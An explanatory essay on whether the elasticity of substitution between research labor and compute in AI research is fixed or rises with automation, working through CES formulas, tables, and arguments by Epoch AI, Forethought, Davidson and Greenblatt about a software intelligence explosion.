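# Whether the elasticity between research labor and compute in AI research is fixed or changes with automation

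## What the elasticity between research labor and compute measures

The two main inputs to AI research are research labor, which is the thinking done by people and increasingly by AI systems, and experimental compute, which is the computing power they use to run experiments. The elasticity of substitution between the two, written σ, measures how easily one can replace the other.

The value of σ matters because AI systems have begun to do AI research. Suppose a lab could run a million AI researchers with the same stock of chips. Progress could become many times faster if σ is high, but if σ is low, the lab would soon reach a limit because its chips can run only so many experiments. People disagree about how large σ is and whether it is constant. Some treat it as a fixed property of the technology. Others expect it to rise as researchers redesign their methods around abundant labor, or to fall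 as they run out of easy ways to substitute labor for compute.

### The inputs of a research project

Moshi, a speech model that holds spoken conversations in real time, illustrates how much labor and compute a research project can use. When Kyutai (2024), a nonprofit research lab in Paris, unveiled the prototype, it reported that a team of eight had built it in six months. The lab later shared its computing logs, which López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026) added up in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*. The novel parts of the model alone took 3,534 training runs. The whole project, over nine months, used 372 GPU-years, the work one graphics processor (the chip that trains most AI models) would do in 372 years. If the team stayed at eight throughout, each researcher had the equivalent of about sixty GPUs running day and night.

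Less than 4% of the compute went into training the models that Kyutai released. Design and tuning took 71%, and debugging and failed runs took almost 14%. Another 11% went to safety analyses and to ablations, which are runs that remove or change one component to see whether it mattered.

Kyutai could have used more labor and less of this compute. A researcher who checks the code twice before launching a run will have fewer failures, and one who takes the time to work out which three variants are worth trying may avoid launching twenty. López-Rauhut and colleagues suggest that better debugging and earlier diagnosis would save a good deal of compute. But most of the 1,472 failed runs were small. Across the project, 13% of the runs used 89% of the compute, and it is much less clear how far extra thought could have replaced those runs.

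"Compute" has three uses in this debate that are easily confused. Training compute goes into the final run that produces a model for release. Experimental compute goes into the runs researchers use to decide what to put in that final run. Inference compute runs finished models, including AI systems that do research. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of research and development compute spending for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% for the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, also Chinese. The rest of the spending covers experiments and other work, such as generating synthetic training data.

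Automation makes research labor and compute harder to count separately, because a lab that runs AI researchers gets its research labor from inference compute. With a fixed stock of chips, running more AI researchers can therefore reduce the number of experiments the lab can run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that internal coding inference had grown 100-fold as a share of the company's research compute in six months.

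In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) uses a σ of 0.61 to measure how well different research tasks substitute for one another when AI can do some of them and only humans can do the rest. The compute in that model is inference compute, and Tadepalli explicitly sets aside the possibility that a shortage of experiments holds back progress. The 0.61 is therefore not an estimate of the elasticity between research labor and experimental compute.

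### The CES formula and the ceiling on speed

The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage change in the cost-minimizing ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. Economists call the inputs complements if σ is below one, meaning that a shortage of either limits output, and substitutes if σ is above one, meaning that either can make up for the other.

Most of the debate relies on the CES function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution", a production formula in which σ is the same at every mix of inputs. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note on the subject, writes it as

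Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of AI software progress, K is experimental compute, L is research labor, and α is a weight between zero and one. The substitution parameter ρ is another way to express σ, since σ = 1/(1 − ρ). The inputs are complements when ρ is negative and substitutes when it is positive. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, Y = K^α · L^(1 − α), in which adding more of either input always raises Y, but by diminishing amounts.

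To see what ρ implies for automated research, choose units so that today's labor, compute and pace of progress all equal one. Now hold K at one and let L grow. If ρ is negative, the term L^ρ shrinks toward zero as L increases, and only the compute term remains. Y therefore approaches α^(1/ρ) and never passes it. With equal weights (α = ½) the formula gives these values:

| ρ | σ | Pace with 1,000 times the labor | Ceiling with unlimited labor |
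|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 times today's | 2 times today's |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5 times | about 6 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 times | 1,024 times |
| 0 | 1 | 32 times | none |

Small differences in σ have very large effects on the ceiling that the pace of research approaches as labor grows. Changing σ from 0.71 to 0.91, which would be a modest revision in most empirical work, raises the ceiling from about 6 to about 1,000. At a thousand times today's labor, the same revision raises the pace only from 5 to 18.

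Equal weights are an assumption that strongly affects the ceiling. In the units chosen above, α equals compute's share of research spending if the lab buys its inputs in cost-minimizing proportions. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that this share is between 0.59 and 0.75 at frontier labs. Figures that Epoch AI, a research group, compiled from company filings are roughly consistent with that range. MiniMax spent $142 million on research and development compute and $48 million on staff in the first three quarters of 2025. The comparison is loose because the compute figure includes final training runs and not all staff are researchers. Raising α from one half to two thirds lowers the ceiling from about 6 to just under 3 at ρ = −0.4, and from 32 to about 8 at ρ = −0.2.

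### Prices and spending shares

No lab has yet run a million researchers on a fixed stock of chips, so anyone who wants to estimate σ needs indirect evidence, and the main kind comes from how labs respond to prices. If w is the wage and r the price of compute, a lab that minimizes its costs under the CES formula will choose

K/L = [α/(1 − α) · w/r]^σ

Suppose the price of compute halves and wages stay the same. If σ = 2, the lab buys four times as much compute per researcher, and its compute spending per researcher doubles. If σ = 1, it buys twice as much, and the split of its budget between compute and wages stays the same. If σ = 0.5, it buys only about 1.4 times as much, and its compute spending per researcher falls by about 30%.

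When one input gets cheaper relative to the other, its share of spending rises if σ is above one and falls if σ is below one. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply this rule to the budgets of four AI companies. The rule works only if labs choose the cheapest mix of inputs at the observed prices, and if those prices are for the inputs used in research. For example, a lab stockpiling chips for next year's products would appear to be substituting compute for researchers.

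### Conditions for a software intelligence explosion

In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI software, the better software allows more or better AI research, and progress keeps accelerating with hardware held fixed. The ceiling in the table is directly relevant to whether this can happen, but σ has to be considered together with how fast ideas get harder to find.

Whitfill and Wu describe the growth of algorithm quality, A, by the equation

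dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

F is the CES function, θ is a constant, and λ (at most one) allows for researchers duplicating each other's work when many of them work in parallel. The exponent φ captures the difficulty of finding ideas: below one, each further percentage improvement in algorithms is harder to find than the last. Once AI systems can fully replace human researchers, L becomes the number of humans plus the number of AI copies the lab can run, and that number grows in proportion to A because better algorithms let the same chips run more copies. Explosive growth then requires:

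- φ > 1 if σ is below one. Fixed experimental compute puts a ceiling on research effort, so growth can keep accelerating only if each discovery makes the next one easier.
- φ + (1 − α)λ > 1 if σ equals one. Additional AI labor always speeds up research, but only in proportion to labor's weight.
- φ + λ > 1 if σ is above one. Labor can stand in for experiments entirely, so the weight of compute drops out.

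Whitfill and Wu find φ > 1 fairly implausible because it would mean that a constant number of human researchers could set off an explosion without help from AI. When σ is above one, the condition for an explosion is the same as in simpler models that leave out experiments. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* cautions that such a model overstates the case for an explosion if experiments matter a lot and software progress does little to reduce their cost.

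People who agree on σ can still disagree about the outcome. At σ = 1, Ho and Whitfill give compute a weight of about two thirds, which divides their estimates of the returns to research by three and puts all of them below the threshold. Forethought also assumes σ = 1 but judges the returns to be comfortably above the threshold. These conditions also apply only to the long run. If σ is below one and φ is at most one, progress can still become several times faster, or thirty times faster, before it levels off and then slows as ideas become harder to find.

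### Four meanings of a changing elasticity

In the CES formula σ is constant by construction, so falling returns to labor don't show that σ has changed. With ρ fixed at −0.2 and equal weights, 1% more labor raises the pace of progress by 0.5% today, but by only 0.2% once labor has grown a thousandfold, while σ stays at 0.83. The falling percentage is labor's output elasticity, which measures how output responds to a change in labor alone. Cunningham and colleagues are referring to output elasticities when they write that elasticities need not be constant, and they point out that the substitutability of labor and compute governs how fast an output elasticity falls. Someone who claims that σ itself changes could mean any of four things.

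The elasticity, σ, may vary with the ratio of research labor to compute, so an estimate made at one ratio may be wrong at a very different one. At Kyutai's sixty chips per researcher, a few more people could have saved enough compute to cover their cost by catching bugs before launch. With thousands of researchers per chip, those bugs would already have been caught and further savings would have to come from elsewhere, so σ might be lower. It might also be higher, if some ways of replacing experiments are worthwhile only when labor is extremely cheap. Forethought notes that economists often estimate σ in settings where the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold, whereas AI labor could grow by several orders of magnitude.

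The elasticity may depend on how much time researchers have to adjust. A lab that doubles its research staff still has the same tools and queue of experiments the next day. A year later, it may have reorganized its work around the larger staff. The short-run elasticity measures how easily labor and compute substitute for each other while research methods stay the same, and the long-run elasticity measures this after researchers have redesigned their methods for the new mix of labor and compute. Both elasticities can be stable. Forethought adds that fast-thinking AI researchers might finish the redesign in days or weeks, in which case the amount of time elapsed would be a poor guide to which elasticity applies.

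The technology of research may itself change over time. If researchers found a reliable way to predict the result of a large training run from very small ones, labor could replace large runs more easily, at any mix of inputs and over any span of time. This would be true even if the discovery had nothing to do with labor becoming abundant. The field could also move toward techniques whose benefits appear only at large scale, which would make large runs harder to replace with labor. In either case, data from 2014 would be weak evidence about the elasticity in 2026.

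Finally, someone may have redefined the inputs. Chips matter to research because they run experiments, and the size of a useful experiment may grow along with the models. A near-frontier experiment is one whose size is a fixed fraction of the largest current training run; Forethought gives 1% of a lab's compute as an example. Whitfill and Wu count the number a lab can run as

E = x · (research compute) / (training compute)

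where x says how far researchers can scale down an experiment and still learn what they need. If research compute equals training compute, the lab can afford one full-size experiment, or 1,000 experiments at a thousandth of the size if those are informative enough. If its research compute then grows fivefold while its training runs grow tenfold, the lab has far more compute than before and half as many near-frontier experiments. More efficient algorithms do not change the count, since they stretch research compute and training compute equally.

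The elasticity between labor and raw compute can be quite different from the elasticity between labor and near-frontier experiments, even if nobody changes how they do research. Using the same company data for both, Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58 when the second input is raw compute and at −0.10 when it is near-frontier experiments. The second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

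## The case that the elasticity is low and stays low

People who expect compute to limit automated research point out that machine learning is empirical. Researchers rarely know whether a change to a model will help until they have trained something with it, and training takes compute. More researchers, or faster ones, can choose their experiments better, but they still need the results. On this view, automation changes who does the thinking and how much gets done but doesn't remove the need for experiments, so the elasticity σ is below one today and stays there.

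### Epoch AI's argument

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* treats software progress as the result of two inputs, researchers' effort and the data that experiments generate. If the two are complements, AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips would speed up progress only until experiments ran short. After that, the lab would need more GPUs. As evidence, the essay cites a comparison of software fields in which AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each at about three to four times a year.

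Tamay Besiroglu, who co-founded Epoch AI, and his former colleague Ege Erdil made a fuller case on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025. Besiroglu said that in traditional software, too, algorithms improve at roughly the pace of Moore's law, by about 30% a year. New algorithms also tend to come from labs with many GPUs rather than from academia. Several of the major ones made better use of hardware, including the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, which made it possible to use more chips in parallel.

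Some evidence suggests that advances need testing at scale, but people dispute it. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest post for Epoch AI, reports a literature review in which the largest algorithmic advances took large amounts of compute to develop and validate. A critic on LessWrong replied that the three largest advances the post identifies all began at tiny scale.

Most of this evidence shows that compute matters a lot, which could be true without a low σ. Even with σ at one, a large weight α on compute in the CES formula would make GPU-rich labs more productive and tie software progress to hardware. Epoch AI concedes that we can't infer from the matching growth rates how complementary the inputs are. Host Dwarkesh Patel's counterexample, that OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind with less compute, doesn't settle the question either. Erdil answered that if the inputs are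 complements, either can be the bottleneck, and a lab that wastes its chips will fall behind.

The case for a low σ therefore relies on evidence from other parts of the economy. Epoch AI cites an estimate of 0.7 for labor and capital in US manufacturing, and concludes that a σ this low would end a software intelligence explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. The economists Jones and Tonetti find that "weak links" slow the gains from automation, because the elasticity between tasks is well below one. Epoch AI adds that software libraries, AI coding tools and laboratory equipment had already automated a good deal of research without dramatic acceleration. But that evidence, like Jones and Tonetti's, is about substitution between tasks, not between thinking and experiments.

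Epoch AI calls all of this evidence low-quality and doesn't rule out a σ of one or more. Besiroglu says the data are poor because labs rarely scale up one input without the other. Erdil argues that even asking researchers how they would manage with a thirtieth of their compute is of limited use, because each would still benefit from discoveries by others who had kept all their compute.

### Better experiments as a one-time gain

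A million AI researchers could get more out of each chip, for example by stopping hopeless runs early. The skeptic in Forethought's account of the debate accepts this but argues that the gain comes only once. In this view, after researchers have fully optimized their experiments, they again have to wait for results, and each new idea takes more experiments to find than the last.

Compute-augmenting progress lets the same chips do more experimental work. In the CES formula, it multiplies K by some factor h and leaves ρ unchanged. This raises the ceiling on the pace of research from α^(1/ρ) to h · α^(1/ρ) but does not remove it. With equal weights and ρ = −0.4, a tenfold gain lifts the ceiling from about 6 times today's pace to about 57 times.

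In a simple case of Whitfill and Wu's growth equation, λ = 1 and φ = 0, so algorithms improve at a percentage rate proportional to research effort divided by the quality they have already reached. Suppose that algorithms now get three times better each year, and that better experiments multiply research effort by ten. Progress is ten times faster at first, but it slows as new ideas get harder to find. After about ten months, algorithms are ten times better, which would have taken about two years at today's pace. By then, progress has slowed to today's pace and is still slowing.

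A one-time gain like this does leave σ unchanged, but it need not be small. If better experiments multiplied research effort by a thousand, the same equation would give about six years of progress in eleven months before the pace fell back to today's.

The gain also might not stop. Forethought points out that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Skeptics reply that only near-frontier experiments matter, a claim that is also important for explaining the history of the field.

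### Greenblatt's objection

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a harder problem for a low, fixed σ in a comment on Tom Davidson's note for Forethought. He wrote that in the 13 years since AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom, the compute available for AI experiments had grown by a factor of about 100 million, while the human labor going into frontier research had grown by a factor of only 1,000 to 10,000.

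Complements can't grow that far apart without more of one adding almost nothing. If the gap is 4.5 orders of magnitude, ρ = −0.4, and a little more labor would help as much as a little more compute today, the formula implies that doubling the number of researchers in 2012 would have sped up progress by about 1%. If the inputs were balanced in 2012 instead, doubling a lab's chips today would add about 1%. Greenblatt finds it obvious that more researchers would have helped even when labs had a hundredth of their present compute.

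A low σ also implies that compute's share of budgets should have fallen as chips got cheaper. Figures for OpenAI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* suggest that it rose. From late 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, so pay per employee would have had to rise by more than half every year to keep the shares level. Growth in compute spending has not slowed since. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, although that total isn't limited to research.

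Compute has become far cheaper relative to labor, so, as one reply in the thread pointed out, labs should be using more of it per researcher at any σ above zero. But at a σ as low as 0.71, a shift of 4.5 orders of magnitude in the ratio of compute to labor requires a shift of 6.3 orders in relative prices. Compute would have had to become three times cheaper relative to wages every year for 13 years, while Moore's law, on Besiroglu's figure, gives about 30% a year. Another defense is that better tools have made each researcher more productive, but they would have had to do so about 30,000-fold to close the gap.

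Davidson found the objection compelling against the raw-compute version of the model, and took it as a further reason to put ρ above −0.2. Even −0.2 looks hard to defend given this history, since it implies that doubling the number of researchers in 2012 would have added only about 8%.

### Counting experiments instead of chips

To fix this, Davidson replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, which depends on the ratio of a lab's total compute to the compute of its largest training run. Both have grown enormously, so their ratio has changed much less than either. He guesses that over the past decade the number of near-frontier experiments has fallen a bit, while labor has grown by two orders of magnitude, or by only one after adjusting for lower average quality and duplicated work.

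A tenfold shift in the input ratio is consistent with ρ = −0.4. If the inputs started out balanced, the benefit of 1% more labor would have dropped from 0.5% to about 0.3%, so researchers would still be well worth hiring. The repair also explains the budgets, because labs have to buy much more compute just to keep the number of near-frontier experiments constant. Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier regression, which estimates σ close to zero, is further evidence that the elasticity is low.

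Davidson isn't convinced by the repaired version. He argues that if near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck and their number fell, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past ten years. A commenter replied that the number per lab may not have fallen, since a lab that spends 100 times more on each model can still spend half that amount on 500 experiments at a thousandth of full size. Davidson thinks, without much confidence, that OpenAI's biggest runs took far less than 10% of its compute in 2015 but no longer do. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took just under 10% in 2024, which allows for a smaller decline in the number of near-frontier experiments than he has in mind.

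Greenblatt's thought experiment about slow researchers also tests the repaired version. In it, a company has OpenAI's resources, but its employees are aliens who think ten times slower than humans, and the best of them is about as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. Greenblatt expects this company to make progress perhaps ten times more slowly than OpenAI. By symmetry, a company whose employees think ten times faster than humans and all match the best human researchers should progress perhaps ten times faster than OpenAI, or more. He says it would be surprising if the returns to better labor stopped at exactly the level of OpenAI's staff.

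But the symmetry is an extra assumption. With ρ = −0.4 and equal weights, aliens whose labor counted for 1/32 of OpenAI's would be ten times slower, while a staff worth 32 times OpenAI's would be only about three times faster. Nothing special happens at the human level in that calculation. The thought experiment is more of a problem for a σ near zero, where labor would be very valuable up to its present level and additional labor would be almost worthless. Even then, there is an explanation for why the change would come at the present level, since labs choose how many people to hire and how many chips to buy. A lab with slow researchers would not have bought chips it couldn't use.

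Davidson worries instead that if experiments and labor are strong complements, the aliens should have no use for more compute, because they can't write code fast enough to use what they have. He finds that implausible, since they could, for example, automate the search for better architectures or run every experiment at full scale. He calls this objection probably the strongest argument against the near-frontier version, though not a devastating one.

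### A model in which only compute can be the limit

Greenblatt suggested that someone who wants to keep a low ceiling on the gains from labor could give up the symmetry of the CES formula. In his asymmetric model more compute always speeds up research, while more labor multiplies the pace only up to some cap that mostly doesn't depend on how much compute there is. A simple way to write this is

Y = K^a · m(L)

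where a is positive and m(L) rises with labor toward a fixed maximum. The same staff can always use more chips by running bigger experiments. More staff can't make up for a shortage of chips forever, because at some point they have designed the experiments as well as anyone could, and splitting the compute into many smaller runs only makes the results worse.

This model fits the history. Compute can grow 100 million-fold without labor becoming a hard limit, and compute's share of spending rises as labor approaches its cap. The model also implies that if a lab keeps scaling up compute and labor together, further labor eventually has no value, which Greenblatt calls somewhat crazy. Davidson finds this less strange, since researchers might learn nothing from experiments a billionth the size of the largest run, but he agrees that such limits probably wouldn't matter before research was ten times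 faster. Greenblatt offered the model in support of a view he doubts. I think the most important weakness, present in both men's reasoning, is that nobody has measured the cap and past growth in compute can't reveal it.

After this exchange, the claim that σ is low between labor and raw compute is no longer defensible. A low σ between labor and near-frontier experiments is still defensible, as is a cap on labor's contribution, but only if small experiments can't substitute for large ones.

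Epoch AI's latest argument, in Trammell's (2026) *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, is about time instead. Some steps in an experiment must wait for earlier ones, and researchers need to divide up their work and learn from each other's results. So only so much research effort is useful at any given moment, although better tools can raise the limit. Greenblatt's objection doesn't apply, because the limit isn't the quantity of compute. Davidson considered a similar idea in 2025 but rejected its strong form, in which expanding research beyond a certain size would be pointless. He says this has never happened in practice. Trammell expects the switch to AI researchers to bring a large one-time jump in how many can usefully work at once, and still thinks that automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion.

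### The first year of full automation

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* considers AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times faster, which amounts to 900 times today's labor. The table shows the growth equation's results for this scenario with chips held fixed, again assuming λ = 1, φ = 0 and algorithms that currently improve threefold a year. Labor keeps growing during the year because better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers.

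| Assumptions | Pace at the start | Software progress in the first year | Pace at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.71, compute weight of two thirds | 2.5 times today's | 1.2 years' worth | 0.7 times today's |
| σ = 0.71, equal weights | 5 times | 1.7 years' worth | 0.8 times |
| σ = 0.71, equal weights, experiments ten times more efficient | 39 times | 3.7 years' worth | 0.9 times |
| σ = 1, equal weights | 30 times | 5.2 years' worth | 1.7 times |

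If σ is low and experiments don't become more efficient, progress surges for a few months in the first year and then slows to below today's pace, unless the lab gets more chips. Forethought gives about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one. It attributes only half of recent progress to software, so three years of overall progress would take about six years' worth of software progress. A tenfold one-time gain from better experiments closes more than half of the gap between σ = 0.71 and σ = 1, so the size of that gain matters about as much for the first year as σ does.

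If the elasticity is low, a lab with abundant AI labor would also gain much more from adding chips than from adding AI researchers. At 900 times today's labor, with σ = 0.71 and equal weights, 1% more chips would speed up progress by 0.94%, and 1% more AI researchers by 0.06%.

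## The case that abundant AI labor would raise the elasticity

The results for a lab with 900 times today's labor keep ρ fixed while almost everything else about the lab changes. In an April 2025 note for Forethought, Tom Davidson argues that this is the wrong way to forecast automated research, because labs with abundant AI labor would find ways of doing research that rely less on compute. An elasticity estimated from today's methods, or from other industries, would then be too low.

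### Redesigning research for abundant labor

Labs developed today's research methods while skilled researchers were scarce, so it often makes sense to launch a training run instead of having someone spend a week working out what it would probably show. If millions of AI researchers arrived and kept working this way, most of them would be waiting for chips, and progress wouldn't speed up much. Davidson accepts this part of the skeptics' case but expects the AI researchers to then redesign the work to make better use of their labor. For the lab with 900 times today's labor, a redesign that raised ρ from −0.4 to zero would increase the pace of progress from 5 times today's to 30 times.

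Davidson takes the idea from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed in 2003 that economies can't make full use of extra labor until they invent production processes that suit it. Inventing those processes could take human organizations years or decades. Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI researchers might need only days or weeks, in which case we might observe a ρ close to zero. But fast thinking would shorten only part of the job, because a lab would still have to test its new methods on the same chips.

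This argument doesn't require the short-run elasticity to rise. A lab could face a σ of 0.7 each time its labor supply jumps and a σ of 1 after it has adjusted. During a software intelligence explosion the labor supply would keep jumping, so the short-run figure would remain the relevant one unless the lab redesigned its methods at least as fast as its AI workforce grew.

Davidson also gives a toy example, credited to Ryan Greenblatt, in which labor completely replaces compute. Infinitely many AI researchers could do the arithmetic of a neural network in their heads and so simulate any experiment without a computer. If that is possible even in principle, ρ can't be negative in the limit. But AI researchers run on chips, and a model that imitates a training run by reasoning through each multiplication would use far more compute than the run itself. The example works only if labor uses no compute,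 so it is weak evidence about a lab with a fixed stock of chips.

### How many low-compute routes progress needs

Davidson lists his reasons in roughly ascending order of importance and ends with what he calls the "strongest link" framing. A CES function with a negative ρ describes a weakest link, because output stalls if either input does. But there may be several routes to better AI, and progress needs only one to work. Researchers might extrapolate from small experiments, design better experiments, use models to produce training data for their successors, or improve the scaffolding, which is the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks. Each route has its own ρ, and labs would move to whichever made the best use of abundant labor. On this view, the compute objection succeeds only if compute limits every route.

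Suppose a lab's current method has ρ = −0.4 and equal weights, while an alternative has ρ = 0 but is only a tenth as productive at today's labor. At 900 times today's labor, the current method gives 4.8 times today's pace and the alternative only 3 times, so the lab has no reason to switch. At 10,000 times the labor, the alternative gives 10 times today's pace and the current method 5.3 times. At a million times, the figures are 100 and 5.6. One such method is therefore enough to remove the ceiling, but a lab might gain little from it during the first jump in labor, and a study of today's labs would not detect it.

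The alternative also has to keep producing improvements. If better scaffolding makes AI systems ten times more useful and then yields no further gains, the lab is left with its other methods, which have a lower ρ. Labs could still avoid the ceiling by moving from one such alternative to another, but only while they kept finding new ones.

A more serious difficulty is that the routes may not be alternatives. If a lab can't trust any new idea until it has tested it in a large training run, switching routes won't help, because every route ends in that test. Switching also won't help if progress needs better architectures, better data and better scaffolding together. One route that avoids compute is enough for a high long-run elasticity if it can produce better AI by itself, but if research is a series of necessary steps, labor has to be able to replace compute in every step.

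The routes on Davidson's list differ in how much compute they save. Small experiments, better designs and early stopping all get more out of each chip, but they still need training runs. Scaffolding needs no new training run, though researchers have to run models to test it, and generating data with a model can take a lot of inference compute. Forethought concedes in its later paper on the speed of an explosion that labs may have to use significant compute to produce high-quality data. This could matter a lot, because better data may account for most software progress, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

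Scale-dependent algorithms, whose benefits grow with the size of the training run, are a particular problem for the route that relies on small experiments. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Davidson and James Tillman discuss the transformer and mixture of experts, an architecture that uses only part of a model at a time, as breakthroughs that help only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example in which mixture of experts makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations 4 times as efficient. A researcher with only enough compute for the smaller run might well have dropped the idea.

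Davidson agrees that scale-dependent algorithms count against an explosion but thinks the effect is small, because AI companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months. In that time, a lab's training runs don't grow enough for the lab to mistake much of the benefit of scale for better algorithms. This is a reason to trust the measured rate of past progress, but it doesn't show that AI researchers with small experiment budgets could find the next scale-dependent algorithm, as the small-experiment route requires.

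### More researchers and better researchers

Davidson's other reasons concern the evidence from other sectors. The estimates of ρ he has heard of range from −1.2 to −0.15, and most are based on much smaller changes in the input ratio than automation would bring. He adds that economists use the CES function largely for its convenient theoretical properties, and that nobody has tested it over several orders of magnitude. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts based on ρ = −0.4, but it applies equally to forecasts based on ρ = −0.1, including his own.

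These estimates also measure the effect of more workers, while automated research would have smarter and faster workers too. The Forethought note cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times faster at a company where every researcher is as good as the top employee than at one where every researcher is as good as the median employee. Suppose that better researchers simply count as more labor, and that labor and compute have equal weights at the all-median company. Then ρ = −0.4 can't produce this answer, since even unlimited labor would make that company only 5.7 times faster. At ρ = −0.2, the top researchers would have to be worth about 100 times as much labor as the median ones.

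But the best researchers both get more done and choose better experiments, so the lab learns more from each chip. If the top researchers were worth six times as much labor as the median ones and also got six times as much from the compute, progress would be six times faster whatever the elasticity. The survey is therefore a reason to expect large gains from smarter AI, but it provides little evidence about the elasticity.

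The gains from faster thinking don't depend on a higher σ either. Forethought's model of an explosion assumes σ = 1 throughout and equal weights in its median case. It also includes a penalty for parallel researchers duplicating each other's work. Having thirty times as many researchers speeds up software progress 2.8-fold, while making the existing researchers think thirty times faster speeds it up 5.5-fold, because there are no additional people to duplicate work.

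Method redesign and better labor therefore have to be judged separately. If AI researchers found a way to replace large runs with reasoning, a lab could benefit from adding more of the same researchers, and the long-run elasticity would be higher. If they were just more talented, the lab would progress faster but could still reach a ceiling as it added more of them. Davidson recommends a higher ρ for both reasons. The two are connected in practice, since smarter researchers would presumably redesign methods better and faster.

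### Davidson's numbers

Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, or σ between 0.83 and 1. He bases this mainly on how fast software could improve if trillions of maximally superintelligent researchers worked on it with today's compute. After talking to AI researchers about what such a workforce could do, he finds a maximum below 10 times today's pace implausible and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. If labor and compute have equal weights, these limits correspond to ρ = −0.3 and ρ = −0.2. He adds that manufacturing studies probably overstate the bottleneck in AI research, because a washing machine factory would gain much less from optimizing every part of its operation and has no equivalent of running experiments at a smaller scale.

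The range for ρ is thus mostly a judgment about the maximum speed, and the ρ that a given maximum implies depends on the weights. If compute has a weight of two thirds, a maximum of 30 times today's pace implies a ρ of −0.12 instead of −0.2. The judgment also includes gains from better experiments, which multiply the compute term in the formula. If AI researchers make experiments a little over five times more efficient, a ρ of −0.4 gives the same maximum of 30. A skeptic could therefore accept Davidson's view of the maximum speed and still hold that the elasticity is low.

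Davidson argues that the exact value within his range matters little while labor is 10 to 1,000 times the human contribution, but matters a lot once it is about 100,000 times as large. He defines a software intelligence explosion as an at least 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in under a year, without more hardware. Effective training compute counts better algorithms as if they were additional chips, so algorithms would have to become that much more efficient.

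The table tests this with equal weights. The last two columns use Whitfill and Wu's growth equation for a lab that starts with 900 times today's labor. They assume that λ = 1 and that algorithms currently improve threefold a year. The higher φ is, the more slowly ideas get harder to find.

| ρ | Pace with 1,000 times the labor | Pace with 100,000 times the labor | Software progress in the first year if φ = 0 | Lowest φ that gives an explosion on Davidson's definition |
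|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 10 times today's | 20 times today's | 2.6 years' worth | 0.89 |
| −0.1 | 18 times | 66 times | 3.5 years' worth | 0.67 |
| 0 | 32 times | 316 times | 5.2 years' worth | 0.34 |

The differences are smaller at 1,000 times today's labor, as Davidson claims, but they are already threefold, and they double the progress made in the first year. They matter even more for an explosion as he defines it. If the AI workforce grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, a lab that improves its algorithms 100,000-fold will go well past the point where he agrees that ρ makes a big difference. An explosion can happen at ρ = 0 even if ideas get harder to find fairly quickly, but at ρ = −0.2 it can happen only if they get barely any harder to find.

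In April, Davidson put the chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10 to 40%, and called the numbers very tentative. His later forecasts are hard to compare with that one. In August 2025, he and Tom Houlden gave a 60% chance that an explosion would compress three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. They estimated that effective training compute had been growing about tenfold a year, so a gain of five orders of magnitude is roughly five years of progress, and its probability should lie between 20% and 60%. That is a little higher than his April range. But their model assumes σ = 1, which Davidson had called likely a bit too high. It accounts for fixed hardware by lowering the returns to research instead, which cuts the number of software doublings per doubling of cumulative research labor from about 4 to 1.7.

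METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that AI was already speeding up AI research by much more than Davidson (2026) had expected. In November 2026, he responded in *Updates from METR report* with what he called a moderate update towards an intelligence explosion with compute held fixed, and a stronger update towards early automation. A large speed-up today is weaker evidence about the elasticity than about early automation, because labs have been adding chips as well as AI labor.

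In another of his models, an explosion depends less on the elasticity within software research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) allows progress in one field to raise productivity in others and higher output to pay for more research. It finds that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks fast enough. In the paper's simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. This process is much slower than the one in Davidson's note, and growth doesn't have to come entirely from software improvements on a fixed stock of chips.

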